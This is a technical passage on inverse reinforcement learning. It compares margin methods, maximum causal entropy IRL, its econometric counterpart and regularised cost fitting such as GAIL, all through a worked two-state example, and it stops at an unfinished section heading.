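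When the expert makes mistakes, the margin can disappear. The noisy expert of the two-state world lies inside the triangle, so once all three corners are on the list, no cost has a positive margin. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford University lecture notes, points out that the first step may then return zero weights, and calls this "obviously not the appropriate solution". Zero weights are useless as an estimate of the cost, but the imitation still succeeds by Abbeel and Ng's standard, because a mixture of the three corner policies matches the noisy expert exactly, including its mistakes.

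### Margins that grow with the difference

The margin rule so far demands the same lead over every rival on its list. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, demand a bigger lead over policies that differ more from the expert. The designer chooses a non-negative loss ℓ(s,a) for each action in each state, usually zero where the action agrees with the demonstration. A policy's loss L(π) is the sum of its occupancies multiplied by these numbers. For a single demonstration and a cost with weights w on known features, the problem is

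$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\xi \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_E) \ge L(\pi) - \xi\ \text{ for every feasible } \pi.$$

This formulation fixes the required lead and minimises the size of the weights, which has the same effect as fixing the size and maximising the lead. The allowance ξ lets the expert fall short of the required lead, with a penalty of C per unit. When there are several demonstrations, possibly on different maps, each has its own constraint and allowance, and all share the same w.

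Policies close to the expert no longer cause trouble, and the constraint can cover every feasible policy instead of a chosen list. In the two-state world, let the loss be 1 for staying in A and 1 for moving out of B. A policy that departs from the expert's action with probability q at each step has a loss of 2q, so the required margin shrinks to zero as q does. The cost gap and the loss are both linear in the occupancies, so we only need to check the corners of the feasible set. Always staying must cost at least 2 more than the expert, and always moving at least 2/3 more. If C is large enough to keep ξ at zero, the smallest cost function that satisfies both constraints is (0.6, −0.2, −0.6, 0.2).

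Under this cost, every policy's gap equals its loss. The designer set the loss for always staying at three times the loss for always moving, so the gap under the learned cost is also three times as large. With many maps and few features, the loss would have less influence on the learned cost, because a single set of weights has to fit all the demonstrations. But the loss still helps determine whatever the demonstrations leave open.

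The allowance also helps with a noisy expert. With the same loss, the cost (0.6, −0.2, −0.6, 0.2) needs an allowance of 0.2, while the zero cost needs one of 2, so the first is a better solution than the zero cost for any C above about 0.22. This supports the claim in the Stanford notes that maximum margin planning can return a reasonable answer where Abbeel and Ng's first step cannot. However, the designer had to mark the slips as mistakes, by giving them a loss, before seeing what the method would infer.

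Ratliff and colleagues use a subgradient method because solving the whole problem with a quadratic programming solver is at least as hard as solving an MDP by linear programming. The method finds the lowest-cost policy under c − ℓ, where subtracting ℓ temporarily lowers the cost of departing from the expert. It then raises the cost of features that this policy uses more than the expert does and lowers the cost of those it uses less. Each update requires solving a planning problem again, for which they can use a fast route planner.

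They applied the method to route planning for outdoor robots. On one map, they demonstrated a path that kept to the road and, separately, a path that seemed chosen to stay hidden. The costs learned from each path produced correspondingly different routes in a part of the map held out from training. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, later extended the method to construct new features during training.

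### Doing at least as well under every cost

All these methods look for one cost that favours the expert. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, instead look for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every cost in a class. They object that Abbeel and Ng's learner, by matching the expert's feature expectations, performs close to the expert's level even when the expert is bad.

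They assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature. In terms of costs, more of any feature is never better, so the weights are non-negative, and we can scale them to sum to 1. The learner solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w}\ \left[w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\right],$$

where π may be a mixture of policies. The learner could always copy the expert and get zero, so the value is never positive. If it is negative, the learner is sure to do better than the expert by at least that amount, whatever the true weights are.

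By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't affect the value. With the maximum first, this is the separation objective restricted to the class, which reaches zero only if some cost in the class makes the expert optimal. So the learner can guarantee an improvement over the expert exactly when no cost in the class makes the expert optimal or, equivalently, when some policy has less of every feature than the expert.

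The noisy expert is such a case. Suppose the designer knows only that time spent in A and moves between states are both undesirable. The noisy expert's discounted totals are 1.1 for time in A and 1.08 for moves. The learner's best choice is to follow the intended policy with probability 0.99 and otherwise stay in A forever, which gives totals of 1.01 and 0.99. Both totals are 0.09 lower than the expert's, so the learner improves on the expert by 0.09 under every cost in the class. The small chance of staying in A is there in case moving is worse than spending time in A.

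Improving on the expert depends on knowing the signs of the features. If the designer is unsure and also includes the negative of each feature, the class contains the zero cost, the value is zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert, as Syed and Schapire point out. In their driving simulator, a "bad" expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and went off the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced the expert's rate of 2.23 collisions per second, while the policy learned by Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions. A third run with no expert also drove at medium speed without collisions, so the improvement probably came from the signs of the features rather than from the bad expert's demonstration. The demonstration did matter when the expert was fast and indifferent to collisions, since the learner kept the expert's speed and cut collisions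 from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

The number of rounds their algorithm needs grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's. Syed and colleagues later solved the same game as a single linear programme over occupancies, which was up to a hundred times faster in their experiments.

### Whether true costs have large margins

The alternatives an expert passes over are often not much worse than the one chosen. A commuter may choose between two routes that take nearly the same time, and someone watching sees only the choice. The widest margin is therefore not a claim about how much worse the expert's alternatives were.

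Suppose the true cost in the two-state world is (1, 1.9, 0, 1). Leaving A costs 1.9, slightly less than the 2 it costs to stay there forever, so the expert leaves. The expert behaves as before, so the margin rule with entries between −1 and 1 still returns (1, 1, −1, 1), under which always staying is as bad as always moving. Now suppose each attempt to leave A fails with probability p. The expert would stay in A if p exceeded 0.1, but an agent that minimised the learned cost would keep trying to leave for any p below 1.

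The usual reply is that the margin is only a rule for choosing among costs that fit the data equally well. Users of support vector machines can prefer the widest gap between two classes without believing that the classes are far apart. A wide gap also protects against errors in estimating the expert's occupancy. If the estimate is off by a vector e, the expert's total under c is off by c·e, and the expert still wins if the gap is larger than that. When the squares of the costs sum to at most 1, a gap of 1.195 is enough for any error of Euclidean length below 1.195. When each cost lies between −1 and 1, a gap of 2 is enough for any error whose entries have absolute values summing to less than 2. Choosing a bound on the cost therefore means choosing which measurement errors to guard against, and a designer may know something about those errors.

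This reply seems right for imitation in the environment where the expert was observed, since any cost that makes the expert uniquely optimal will reproduce its behaviour there. It doesn't help with the sticking door, where the right action depends on how large the expert's lead was. An expert who was nearly indifferent would probably stay in A by mistake more often than one with a lot to lose, so the frequency of these mistakes might reveal the near-tie. None of these methods models the expert as making costlier mistakes less often.

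## Adding entropy so that every rival policy counts

An expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones reveals more than which policy is best. To use that information, we need a model in which the expert sometimes takes the worse action, with odds that depend on how much worse it is. Maximum causal entropy IRL provides one by adding a single term to the separation objective:

$$G(c) = \min_{\pi}\left[J_c(\pi) - H(\pi)\right] - J_c(\pi_E).$$

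H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, the expected discounted randomness of its action choices:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\left(-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)\right)\right].$$

Before discounting, a step adds nothing to a policy's causal entropy if the policy always takes the same action in that state, and log 2, or 0.693, if it chooses evenly between two actions. The discount weights sum to 2 in the two-state world, so the uniform policy has a causal entropy of 1.386. The noisy expert, which takes the wrong action with probability 0.1, has a causal entropy of 0.650.

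The minimum is still taken over policies that include the expert's own, so G(c) cannot exceed −H(π_E). It equals −H(π_E) exactly when the expert's policy achieves the minimum, which makes it the soft-optimal policy for c. Under the zero cost, the uniform policy achieves the minimum, and G(0) = −1.386. The maximum of G for the noisy expert is −0.650, so the zero cost is no longer a solution. It would be one only if the expert chose uniformly at random.

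### The soft Bellman equation

The soft-optimal policy solves a planning problem much like the ordinary one. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable value of expected cost minus causal entropy from state s, and let

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

be the value of taking action a first. In each state the agent chooses action probabilities to minimise Σ π(a|s)[Q(s,a) + log π(a|s)]. Write Z(s) for the sum of e^{−Q(s,a)} over actions, and p(a|s) for e^{−Q(s,a)}/Z(s). Then

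$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[Q(s,a)+\log\pi(a|s)\right] = -\log Z(s) + \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)}.$$

The last sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π = p. Therefore

$$V(s) = -\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_c(a|s) = e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)}.$$

The first formula is the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the ordinary minimum with a smoothed one. The second is a softmax policy, in which the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q values. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) derived the soft Bellman recursion in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and their algorithm solves it backwards from the last time step. When there is discounting and no last step, applying the recursion repeatedly converges to its only solution.

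Under the cost (1, 1, 0, 1), the solution is V(A) = 0.235 and V(B) = −0.462. The soft-optimal agent leaves A with probability 0.586 and stays in B with probability 0.794. Leaving B by mistake adds 3/2 to the agent's cost and staying in A by mistake adds only 1/2, so the agent makes the second mistake more often.

The table compares the bare objective F with G, first for the expert that never slips and then for the noisy one.

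| Cost | F, expert | G, expert | F, noisy expert | G, noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1.386 | 0 | −1.386 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.765 | −0.19 | −0.955 |
| (10, 10, 0, 10) | 0 | −0.007 | −1.9 | −1.907 |
| (2.303, 0.105, 0.105, 2.303) | 0 | −0.211 | −0.439 | −0.650 |

For an expert that never makes mistakes, F gives all four costs the same score. With entropy, worse policies also affect the score, since every action contributes to the sum in the soft Bellman equation. Raising the cost of a rival policy therefore raises G even when that policy was already worse than the best one. For the noisy expert, (1, 1, 0, 1) now scores higher than the zero cost. Ten times that cost scores lower than the zero cost, because it gives mistakes in B almost zero probability and the noisy expert makes them one time in ten.

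Near-ties also show up in behaviour. Suppose the true cost is five times (1, 1.9, 0, 1), under which leaving A is only slightly better than staying for ever. The soft-optimal agent stays in A with probability 0.53 on each visit, compared with 0.08 under five times (1, 1, 0, 1). The margin rule could not tell these two agents apart. (The figure is above one half because an agent that stays will face another nearly even choice, for which it gets more entropy.)

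### The likelihood of the demonstrations

The same objective measures how well the softmax policy predicts the expert. Taking logs of the policy gives

$$\log\pi_c(a|s) = V(s) - c(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

Add this up along the expert's behaviour, discounting each step. Each future V cancels the V of the next state, leaving the expected V of the starting state minus the expert's expected cost. The first of these is the minimum in G, so

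$$G(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\log\pi_c(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

Maximising G therefore means choosing the cost that makes a softmax agent most likely to take the expert's actions. For the noisy expert, this raises G from −1.386, the value for guessing each action with a coin flip, to −0.650.

Gleave and Toyer call this a discounted likelihood, and note that with γ below 1 it doesn't correspond to a normalised probability distribution. In the two-state world, the expert's fourth action counts for an eighth as much as its first. A statistician fitting a softmax model would have no obvious reason to discount later actions. Discounting doesn't change the answer if the costs are unrestricted and the expert's policy is known exactly, but it can when the cost has few parameters and fitting one state better means fitting another worse.

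Gleave and Toyer also note that the cancellation needs the demonstrations to follow the environment's transition probabilities, which a finite sample does only approximately. The noisy expert's five-step record, for example, stops early, so adding a constant to every cost can raise the estimated G without limit, as it did for F. But the constant doesn't change the softmax policy, so the likelihood of the recorded actions stays the same. Computing the likelihood action by action is therefore safer with short records.

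### The most random policy that matches the expert

Ziebart and his co-authors arrived at the method from another direction, through the principle of maximum entropy. When many probability distributions fit the known facts, the principle recommends the one with the greatest entropy, because it commits to least beyond those facts. Here the known facts are the expert's feature expectations μ_E, the discounted totals that Abbeel and Ng also matched, and the problem is

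$$\max_\pi H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi)=\mu_E.$$

We can solve the constrained problem by attaching a multiplier to each constraint and maximising H(π) − w·(μ(π) − μ_E) over policies, where w is the vector of multipliers. The maximum is −G(c), with c = w·φ. Minimising this maximum over w is the same as maximising G, so the cost weights are the multipliers on the matching constraints. Ho and Ermon prove that causal entropy is strictly concave over the feasible occupancies, so the minimisation over w has the same value as the constrained problem, and only one occupancy solves the constrained problem.

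The gradient of G with respect to w is μ(π_c) − μ_E. Each update therefore raises the cost of features that the current soft-optimal policy uses more than the expert does, and lowers the cost of those it uses less. Maximum margin planning has nearly the same update, but computes it from a single best policy.

Suppose we fit the noisy expert using only multiples of (1, 1, 0, 1) as costs. The best multiple is about 2.37, which gives the soft-optimal policy the same expected cost under (1, 1, 0, 1) as the expert, 1.19. But this policy slips 26% of the time in A and 3% of the time in B, while the expert slips 10% of the time in each. It scores −0.782, below the unrestricted maximum of −0.650, because the noisy expert's mistakes don't depend on their cost.

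Matching the features also gives a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the expert's expected cost under (1, 1, 0, 1) is 1.19, and its loss is the discounted sum of −log of the probability it assigned to each action the expert takes. By the likelihood formula, forecasting with the policy just described gives a loss of exactly 0.782 for every expert with that expected cost. Any other forecast would have a higher loss if the expert followed this policy. Ziebart and colleagues prove the general result that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case loss.

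They also tested the method against maximum margin planning on a simulated helicopter. They generated five demonstration flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to a controller that was optimal for hovering. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost had an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. The optimal controller for the cost learned with entropy did better than the demonstrations under the original cost. Similarly, in the two-state world, the ordinary lowest-cost policy for (2.303, 0.105, 0.105, 2.303) is the expert's policy without its mistakes.

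### Randomness in the agent and in the world

The first version of the method, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), chose the distribution over whole paths that had the highest entropy while matching the expert's features. In a deterministic environment, each path's probability is then proportional to e raised to minus its cost.

The soft Bellman equation differs from simply applying a softmax to the ordinary Q values, which assume optimal behaviour after the first action. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first turn. A softmax on ordinary values gives both first turns equal probability, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The soft Bellman equation gives the shared turn a higher value because it leads to two good routes, so each route gets 1/3.

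The 2008 experiment used GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. Routes predicted by the maximum entropy model shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes driven, compared with 77.3% for the softmax on ordinary values and 75.3% for maximum margin planning. The three models matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0%, 50.4% and 46.6% of trips, respectively. The gains are statistically significant but fairly small, and a model that chose the fastest route already scored 72.4% on the first measure.

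Gleave and Toyer show that path entropy, the entropy of a whole trajectory, is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions. Maximising it therefore rewards the agent for choosing actions with unpredictable results, as well as for randomness in its own choices. This problem is hard to notice in road networks because they behave predictably. Causal entropy leaves out the entropy of the transitions. It also conditions each action only on what the agent has seen by then, whereas the entropy of actions given the full sequence of states would include information from the future.

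The 2008 formula for random transitions multiplies each path's exponential weight by the probabilities of its transitions. Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. When randomness does affect behaviour, the model can favour risky behaviour. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can take a sure route to its goal or a shortcut that ends in disaster half the time.

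In a simplified version, the agent chooses between a safe action that costs 0 and a gamble that costs either −1 or 100, with equal probability. The safe path has weight 1, the lucky path has weight e/2, or about 1.36, and the unlucky path has weight almost 0. The model therefore predicts that the agent will gamble 58% of the time, although the gamble costs 49.5 on average. In effect, the model treats the agent as if it could choose the lucky outcome for an extra cost of log 2. The soft Bellman equation averages the cost over outcomes before comparing actions, so it gives the gamble a probability of about e^{−49.5}.

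This error also affects the costs we infer. If a careful agent refuses the gamble 99% of the time, and we keep the cost of the bad outcome at 100, the faulty model fits the refusals only if the good outcome has a cost of about 3.9. An outcome the agent would welcome then looks like one it wants to avoid.

The 2010 paper compared the two approaches on simulated pursuit games, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and their moves sometimes failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. The agents didn't follow the softmax rule that the causal model uses, so its advantage didn't come from testing it on data generated by its own rule.

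### The same model in econometrics

Economists had been using this model under another name, dynamic discrete choice. Before each decision, their agent learns a private shock ε_a for every action, which makes that action better or worse on this occasion. It then takes the action with the lowest Q(s,a) − ε_a. The observer never sees the shocks, so the choices look random even though the agent doesn't value randomness.

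The connection depends on the shape of the shocks' distribution. A Gumbel variable with location m and scale 1 is below x with probability exp(−e^{−(x−m)}). If independent Gumbel variables have locations m₁, m₂, …, we can multiply these probabilities to find the distribution of the largest:

$$\Pr\left(\max_i G_i\le x\right)=\exp\left(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{m_i}\right).$$

The maximum of independent Gumbel variables with unit scale and locations m_i is another Gumbel variable, with location log Σ_j e^{m_j}. Variable i is the largest with probability e^{m_i}/Σ_j e^{m_j}. In the choice problem, the locations are −Q(s,a) plus a constant, so the probability of choosing action a is proportional to e^{−Q(s,a)}, which is the softmax policy. The expected value of the best option gives the soft Bellman equation.

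Kang (2026) proves the equivalence in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and states the normalisations it needs. Shocks of scale 1 correspond to an entropy weight of 1. The shocks must also average zero, which requires a location of −0.577 (the negative of the Euler–Mascheroni constant). Another location would shift all the Q values by the same amount and leave the policy unchanged.

We can't tell the two accounts apart from observed states and actions, but they explain differently why the noisy expert stayed in A. In Gleave and Toyer's reading it made a mistake, and in the economists' reading it had a good reason that nobody recorded. Someone designing a machine to help this expert would want to know which is true. In their review of travel models in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) give a related warning that sharing the recursion doesn't make utility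 and reward interchangeable as accounts of behaviour.

The shock story makes one assumption easier to question. The shocks are independent, but routes that share most of their roads should share most of their surprises too. If two of the three routes to a destination differ only in the last block, giving them two-thirds of the traffic between them may be wrong. Tran and colleagues describe extensions that allow correlated shocks. (Whether people choose by softmax at all is a separate, empirical question.)

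### Fixing the unit of cost

We could give the entropy term any positive weight α and minimise J_c(π) − αH(π). Dividing by α shows that this agent behaves the same as one with cost c/α and an entropy weight of 1. Setting the weight to 1 therefore defines the unit of cost, so that if two actions' Q values differ by 1, one is e times as likely as the other.

The entropy term sets the scale of the learned costs, but only relative to the weight we assume for that term. With that weight fixed, multiplying all costs by 10 makes a soft-optimal policy much less random. But an expert who cares twice as much about the outcome produces the same data as one who is half as noisy in choosing. So we can't conclude that a person with larger learned costs has more at stake than another unless we know that the two are equally careful.

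Using a single weight also assumes that the expert takes equal care in every state. The noisy expert errs equally often in both states, perhaps because its hand slips, but the model can represent those errors only as a preference. Under (1, 1, 0, 1), a mistake in B adds three times as much cost as one in A, so equal error rates imply some other cost. Tran and colleagues mention route-choice models whose noise scale varies from place to place. These models relax the assumption, but the modeller then has to separate differences in care from differences in cost.

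### Restating the policy as a cost

When any list of costs is allowed, a solution is available without any planning:

$$c(s,a) = -\log\pi_E(a|s).$$

We can check this by setting V = 0 in every state. Then Q(s,a) = −log π_E(a|s), and the soft Bellman equation gives V(s) = −log Σ π_E(a|s) = −log 1 = 0, which matches the value we set. The soft-optimal policy is e^{−Q} = π_E. For the noisy expert, −log 0.1 = 2.303 and −log 0.9 = 0.105. These values give the last cost in the table, whose score of −0.650 is the maximum.

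This cost function assigns a low cost to pressing "move" in A and "stay" in B, but it gives both states the same value. An agent with this cost function has no reason to prefer either state, so the function doesn't explain why the expert goes to B.

The check doesn't use the transition probabilities, so if we changed them, V = 0 would still solve the equation and the soft-optimal policy would still be π_E. If the door out of A were locked, so that trying to leave had no effect, the agent would still try to leave nine times out of ten, however often it failed. This cost encodes only the expert's policy, so it fails in the same way as a copied policy when the environment changes.

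This cost is also only one of a family that reach the maximum. They are all related by potential shaping, and some of the others do make B the better state to be in. Gleave and Toyer show that adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, recovers log π_E when it converges. Kang describes this quantity as an advantage (how an action compares with the alternatives in the same state). Turning it into a reward requires a further argument about how much of an action's value is immediate and how much comes from the states it leads to.

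Restricting the costs to a few meaningful features usually rules this solution out. In another experiment from the 2010 paper, simulated mechanics chose which car parts to test or replace. The allowed costs depended only on the price to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The fitted model predicted the mechanics' actions better than a model based on how often they had taken each action before, even with a tenth of the training data. A policy copied into a cost table could not have done this, because it contains no information about situations missing from the data. However, the simulation generated the behaviour from those same three features, so the restriction was bound to suit the data.

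### Experts that never slip

The simplest expert, which always moves in A and always stays in B, is the hardest for this method. The log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q values, so an action can have zero probability only if that difference is infinite. With finite costs, the soft-optimal policy therefore gives every action some probability. The expert's causal entropy is zero, so G can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, and no cost function maximises G.

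Suppose we set the costs using the −log formula for an imagined slip rate q. The score is 2 log(1 − q), which rises from −0.211 at q = 0.1 to −0.020 at q = 0.01 and −0.002 at q = 0.001, while the cost of a slip rises from 2.3 to 4.6 to 6.9. An optimiser would keep raising the costs until it reached its iteration limit, so the answer would depend partly on that limit.

The ambiguity of the bare objective also returns, because entropy alone doesn't choose between the costs under which this expert is uniquely optimal. If we multiply any such cost by k, the score tends to zero as k grows, and the costs differ only in how fast this happens. For large k, the shortfall is roughly e^{−kw}, where w is the smallest slack, the least extra cost that a single mistake can add. Under (1, 1, 0, 1) the smallest slack is 1/2, so multiplying that cost by ten gives a shortfall of about e^{−5}, or 0.007, as in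 the table.

If we limit the size of the costs, G has a maximiser again, and for large limits it is the cost function that makes the smallest slack as large as possible. This criterion is close to Ng and Russell's margin. When each entry must lie between −1 and 1, G is highest at (1, −1, −1, 1), where each mistake raises the cost by 2. The margin between whole policies gave (1, 1, −1, 1) under the same limit. Like the −log solution, the entropy solution assigns low costs to the expert's own actions and high costs to the others.

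Real data will often look like this even when the expert does slip. The noisy expert's five-step record contains no example of staying in A, so the likelihood of that record has no maximum either. If an expert slips one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten visits to a state will include no slips. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that every action has nonzero probability. They added that relatively simple modifications would remove the need for this assumption, such as requiring the features to match only within a small tolerance.

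## Penalising costs, and the equivalent problem of matching the expert's behaviour

An expert that never slips leaves the entropy objective without a maximiser, because larger and larger costs fit its behaviour better and better. One remedy is to charge for the costs themselves. Ho and Ermon subtract a penalty ψ(c), called a cost regulariser:

$$\max_c\ \left\{-\psi(c) + \min_\pi\left[J_c(\pi) - H(\pi)\right] - J_c(\pi_E)\right\}.$$

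"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" penalises the cost function because a method that can choose a separate cost for every state and action easily overfits a finite set of demonstrations. The paper's main result is that each penalty corresponds to a measure of how far a learner's occupancy is from the expert's. Fitting a penalised cost and then planning with it gives the same policy as minimising that measure directly, with an entropy term.

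### The convex conjugate

The link between penalties and distances is the convex conjugate. For a function f of a list of numbers, it is

$$f^*(x) = \sup_y\ \left[x\cdot y - f(y)\right].$$

Here y is a cost function c, and x is the difference between two occupancies, ρ_π − ρ_E. The product c·(ρ_π − ρ_E) is the amount by which the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's. So ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) is the largest value, over all cost functions, of this excess minus the penalty on the cost function.

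For the penalty ½‖c‖², the best cost is c = ρ_π − ρ_E, which is positive for whatever the learner does more often than the expert. The conjugate is ½‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖².

### From a fitted cost to a matching problem

Policies and occupancies are interchangeable in this problem, so write H(ρ) for the causal entropy of the policy with occupancy ρ, and let

$$L(\rho,c) = -H(\rho) - \psi(c) + c\cdot(\rho-\rho_E).$$

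The penalised problem is to maximise over c the minimum of L over feasible ρ. The derivation has three steps.

1. Exchange the order, so that the minimum over ρ comes first. The value stays the same under conditions given below.
2. For a fixed ρ, maximise over c. Only the last two terms of L contain c, and their maximum is ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) by definition. What remains is to minimise −H(ρ) + ψ*(ρ − ρ_E).
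3. Check that both problems lead to the same policy. Let c̃ be a cost that solves the first problem, let ρ_A be an occupancy that solves the second, and let v be their common value. Then

$$v = \min_\rho L(\rho,\tilde c) \le L(\rho_A,\tilde c) \le \max_c L(\rho_A,c) = v,$$

so both inequalities are equalities. Therefore ρ_A minimises L(ρ, c̃), which means that it solves the planning problem for the fitted cost. Causal entropy is strictly concave over occupancies, so that planning problem has only one solution, and it must be ρ_A.

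The pair (ρ_A, c̃) is a saddle point, where neither a different occupancy nor a different cost improves its side of the problem. In terms of policies, the result is

$$\text{RL}(\tilde c) = \arg\min_\pi\ \left[-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\right],$$

where RL(c̃) is the soft-optimal policy for the fitted cost. (If the agent never reaches some states, the solution fixes the policy only in the states it does reach.)

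The exchange in the first step requires a convex penalty, so that L is concave in c, and a convex and compact (closed and bounded) set of occupancies. The occupancies of a finite MDP form a polytope, so they meet this condition. The set of costs need not be bounded. Step 3 also requires that some cost c̃ attain the maximum.

Without a penalty, a deterministic expert violates this last requirement, because no finite cost reaches the best possible score. The matching problem still has a solution, the expert's occupancy, but no fitted cost corresponds to it.

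In the reviews published by NIPS, one reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper called the proof for the unpenalised case "quite sloppy" and asked for Slater's condition, a standard test for strong duality. Here the condition requires the expert to take every action with positive probability in every state that any policy can reach. The noisy expert meets this requirement, but the deterministic one does not. The published proof for this case mentions only convexity.

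A penalty that limits the size of the costs restores the saddle point. If every cost must lie between −1 and 1, the fitted cost for the deterministic expert is (1, −1, −1, 1). The soft-optimal policy then departs from the expert's action with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, so the learner is noisier than the expert. Widening the limits to ±3 cuts this probability to 0.25%.

### Costs as prices

With no penalty, the matching problem is to maximise entropy subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state and action. Only ρ_E satisfies these constraints, so the solution is known without computation. The costs are again the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints.

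Without costs, the learner in the two-state world would choose at random, with occupancy (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25). The noisy expert's occupancy is (0.11, 0.99, 0.81, 0.09). The costs have to discourage staying in A and leaving B until the two occupancies match. Ho and Ermon describe older IRL algorithms as repeatedly solving the planning problem under the current costs and then adjusting the costs.

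By the theory of multipliers, the cost of an action equals the rate at which the learner's entropy would increase if the constraint allowed more of that action. The derivative of H(ρ) with respect to ρ(s,a) is −log π(a|s), so one valid cost function is −log π_E(a|s), which merely restates the expert's policy. The flow constraints have their own multipliers, one for each state, which add potential shaping to the cost function.

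This reading makes it harder to treat a fitted cost as a description of what the expert wants. The fitted costs are whatever values make a learner that is rewarded for randomness match the expert's occupancy. They agree with the expert's preferences, up to potential shaping, if the expert trades cost against entropy at the assumed rate, but the derivation holds even if the expert doesn't.

### Exact matching and restricted classes

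A constant penalty has a conjugate that, apart from a constant, is zero when ρ_π = ρ_E and infinite otherwise, so the learner must match the expert exactly. This is usually too strict when ρ_E is estimated from a finite sample. For example, no policy matches the noisy expert's five-step record, so the objective is infinite for every policy. Ho and Ermon point out that in large environments most entries of the estimate are zero only for lack of data, and exact matching would prevent the learner from ever visiting those state-action pairs.

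Even a perfect match with perfect data does not determine the learner's behaviour in states the expert never visits. This is harmless for a single agent in an unchanged environment, but other agents can exploit it. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, adapt a two-player game in which the learned policies have exactly the experts' occupancies. The experts' behaviour in an unvisited state would make a certain deviation unprofitable, but the learned policies behave differently there, so a player who deviates can collect a reward of 1 at every later step.

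Another choice is to let ψ be zero for costs in some class C and infinite outside it. The conjugate is then the largest excess cost under any cost in the class. If the class contains weighted sums of known features, with weights of Euclidean length at most 1, the largest excess is

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2\le 1} w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E) = \lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2,$$

which is the distance that Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning reduces. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, the conjugate is the largest excess on any single feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game. If every cost lies between −1 and 1, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. The entropy term is an addition to the original methods, and its influence fades if we multiply every cost in the class by a large number.

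With few features, an agent can get a perfect score and still imitate the expert poorly. Suppose the only feature is time spent in A, and the noisy expert's total is 1.1. An agent that always leaves A, and leaves B with probability 2/9, has the same total. Yet it never makes the expert's mistake in A, and it makes the expert's mistake in B more than twice as often as the expert does. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to the class of costs, because planning can only recover behaviour that some cost in the class describes.

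### A prior guess at the cost

Junca and Leiva penalise the squared distance from a prior guess ĉ, with a weight α, and leave out the entropy term. In the notation used here, they maximise F(c) − α‖c − ĉ‖². The conjugate of their penalty is

$$\psi^*(x) = \hat c\cdot x + \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{4\alpha}.$$

So the learner minimises its expected cost under the prior plus a charge for departing from the expert. A large α makes the learner plan with the prior and largely ignore the demonstrations, while a small α makes it copy them. Unless other limits on the costs interfere, the fitted cost is

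$$\tilde c = \hat c + \frac{\rho_A-\rho_E}{2\alpha}.$$

With the noisy expert and the prior (1, 1, 0, 1), the fitted cost is (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6) for any positive α up to 0.1125. Every policy in the two-state world ties under this cost, so the expert no longer looks suboptimal. Once α passes 0.21, the learner follows the expert's intended policy without slips. At α = 1 the fitted cost is (0.945, 1.005, 0.095, 0.955). Compared with the prior, both kinds of slip have lower costs and both intended actions have higher ones. This is because the penalty does not distinguish slips from choices, so it treats the expert's errors as evidence that errors have a low cost.

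Junca and Leiva's inventory experiment shows a similar effect. A shop holds up to 15 units and faces random demand averaging 10. The true cost is 3 to order a unit and 0.5 to hold it, and selling it brings in 15. The expert acted as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, so it kept too little stock. With α at 0.1 and a prior of 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for selling, the fitted figures were 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The learned policy matched the true optimum except at the highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

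The learned policy is clearly better than the expert's. The learned cost is less impressive, since two of the three figures barely moved from the prior, and the holding cost moved away from the truth, towards the expert's error. Planning with the prior alone might have worked about as well.

Junca and Leiva insist that the prior come from outside the demonstrations, for example from market prices. In a gridworld they used a cruder prior, which marked a random half of the obstacles and half of the goals and set everything else to zero. With a moderate α, the learned costs were closer to the true ones than without a prior, but too large an α suppressed the obstacles the prior had missed. They leave open how to choose α.

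### A classifier as the cost

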